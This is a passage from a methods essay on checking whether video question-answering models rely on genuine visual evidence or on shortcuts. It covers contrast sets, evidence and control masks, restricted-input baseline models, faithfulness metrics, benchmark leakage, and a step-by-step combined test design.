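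Their results also show that a set of variants can contain its own shortcuts. A classifier trained on original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised ones. One trained on revised reviews scored 89.1% on revisions but only 62.5% on originals. If the revisions had isolated the true evidence, the second classifier should have done well on both.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied what happens when the edits vary only some of the evidence. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on edits that insert words reached 79.3% on new edits of that kind, but 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation. A model trained on ordinary examples reached 69.3% on the negation edits, so training on insertions had made the model worse at handling negation.

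It helps to list the plausible cues in a video benchmark before making any variants. These may include background, clothing, objects, sound, camera movement and option wording. Testers can then report which cues they never varied. They should also include questions whose answers ought to stay the same. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar check for video models that predict physical events, where changing one factor should alter the affected outcome and leave everything unrelated unchanged.

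### Testing the test itself

We can check a faithfulness test by running it on a model known to rely on a shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues did this for the same sentence-pair task, using a classifier trained only on the second sentence of each pair. It couldn't have learned how the two sentences relate, yet it classified 69% of the original pairs correctly. On the revised pairs, it did worse than a blind baseline, so the revised set exposes at least this shortcut.

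The equivalent for video is a network trained on backgrounds alone, such as the one Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained on clips with the people masked. But the network might still respond to a person in an intact clip. To rule this out, the tester should also remove the person from every clip just before the network receives it, including the edited and masked clips used in the test. A few models with restricted inputs can then show whether each part of the test works.

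| What the model receives | Change to a plain background | Evidence mask compared with control mask |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | no effect | no gap |
| Background only | only lucky guesses survive | no gap, or a negative one |
| Marked evidence only | no effect | large gap |

These models also help to interpret the scores. In the invented subset, 150 of 210 correct answers, or 71%, survived the plain background. Suppose an evidence-only model keeps just 80% of its correct answers, because the editing damages some clips, and a background-only model keeps 20% by guessing. If the tested model relies on evidence for a share s of its correct answers and on the background for the rest, then

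0.71 = 0.80s + 0.20(1 − s), so s = 0.86.

About 14% of the correct answers would then depend on the background, half of the 29% suggested by the raw score. This correction assumes that each answer depends on one source or the other, so it fails for models that combine cues or switch to the violin when the stage is gone.

Tests of written explanations often fail this kind of check. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, changed facts encoded in language models so that the real reason for an answer was known. For example, they made one model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first model, a good faithfulness measure should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

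The researchers tested seven measures on four tasks with two models and counted how often each measure scored the faithful explanation higher. No measure did significantly better than the 50% expected from random scores on every task with both models. The most reliable measure rewords the model's reasoning and records how the prediction changes. It was above 50% in all eight combinations of task and model, but significantly so in only five. Another measure, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other on the fact-checking task. A faithfulness test that works for one video model may likewise fail for another.

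They also found that measures based on changes in probability did much better than yes-or-no measures. The measure with the dots fell from 82% to below 1% when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Much of that fall comes from the scoring, which counts a tie between two explanations as a failure to prefer the faithful one. But the flip rate in masking tests is also a yes-or-no measure. If hiding the bow lowers the probability of "playing" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays the same and the flip rate misses the effect.

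The known models also need checking. On one of the four tasks, the altered models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one less than half the time, so the edits had probably not worked. A low score on that task may be due to the edits rather than the measure.

A test should also show no effect when none exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a masking test, researchers could compare two control masks drawn by the same rule, and the average gap should be close to zero. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran a related check on NExT-QA by masking the boxes that one model cited and giving the masked videos to a second model that cites nothing. The gap was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.1. This isn't a perfect null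 test, because the boxes could also cover objects the second model needs.

### How subsets age

Once researchers publish a subset, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. Wu and colleagues note that such overlap is hard to detect when models train on material from across the web. Memorised answers affect each test differently. If a model has memorised that the answer for a clip is "playing the violin", it will also give that answer for the variant with a plain background, which raises its score. On a matched pair with different answers, it will get the second clip wrong unless it has memorised both answers. In a masking test, it will still give the memorised answer when the violin is masked, which makes it look as if the model ignores the evidence.

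Developers may also train on similar edits, which can raise scores without better use of evidence. Keeping part of the subset private helps, but a small private set can reveal only large problems. With 150 public and 150 private questions and scores near 50%, the difference between the two halves has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a leak that adds five points would usually go unnoticed.

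New models can make a subset outdated even if nothing leaks. A stronger model may find evidence outside the marked region that the filter model missed. Other models may answer almost every question correctly, which leaves little room to compare them. Researchers can rerun the blind and masking filters with each new generation of models and publish how many questions no longer pass. They should keep those questions in a separate group, because deleting them would change the sample.

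The timing of a subset also matters. Gardner and colleagues recommend publishing contrast sets together with the original dataset, because later sets may be influenced by the models that exist by then. Publishing them together also means the makers have to decide in advance what a model must do to pass.

### A combined design

For the invented benchmark, a test of evidence use could proceed as follows:

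1. Draw 600 questions at random, each about a different video. If 85% of them can be annotated and the model answers 70% of those correctly, about 357 correct answers remain, slightly more than the 340 needed to detect a five-point gap.
2. Run several models on the question alone, on one frame and on shuffled frames. Record which questions they answer, but don't delete any, since a deletion rule also removes questions answered by luck.
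3. Have two people mark the evidence independently, and record the questions for which this is impossible.
4. Film or edit a partner for each clip, with the same scene but a different correct answer. Make a second variant with the same action and a plain background.
5. Mask the evidence throughout the video, then mask another object of similar size for the same length of time. In a further run, show only the marked evidence.
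6. Put the models with restricted inputs through the same tests, along with a null test.
7. Fix the scoring rules and the smallest gap that matters before running the model of interest, and keep a third of the questions private.

Each result then supports a limited claim.

| Test | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | accuracy close to guessing | the models tested find little help in the wording |
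| Matched pairs | far more pairs correct than with one frame | the model responds to a difference that a single frame doesn't show |
| Plain background | nearly all correct answers survive | those answers don't require the original background |
| Pointing | the model's boxes match both annotators' | the model can locate what people regard as the evidence |
| Evidence and control masks | a clear gap | the answers depend more on the marked content than on a similar object |
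| Marked evidence alone | nearly all correct answers survive | the marked content is enough for the model |

Because the sample is random, each percentage also applies to the whole benchmark, within its interval and after allowing for the questions nobody could annotate.

The results may disagree for the same question, and the pattern of disagreement can suggest why. Suppose the model answers both clips of a violin pair correctly, but still gives the same answers when the bow is hidden. It may be using the violinist's shoulder movements, or the annotators may have missed a reflection of the bow. If the model also answers correctly from the marked bow alone, the bow is sufficient but not necessary, and the model has a second source of evidence in the video. The next mask should cover the violinist's shoulders as well.
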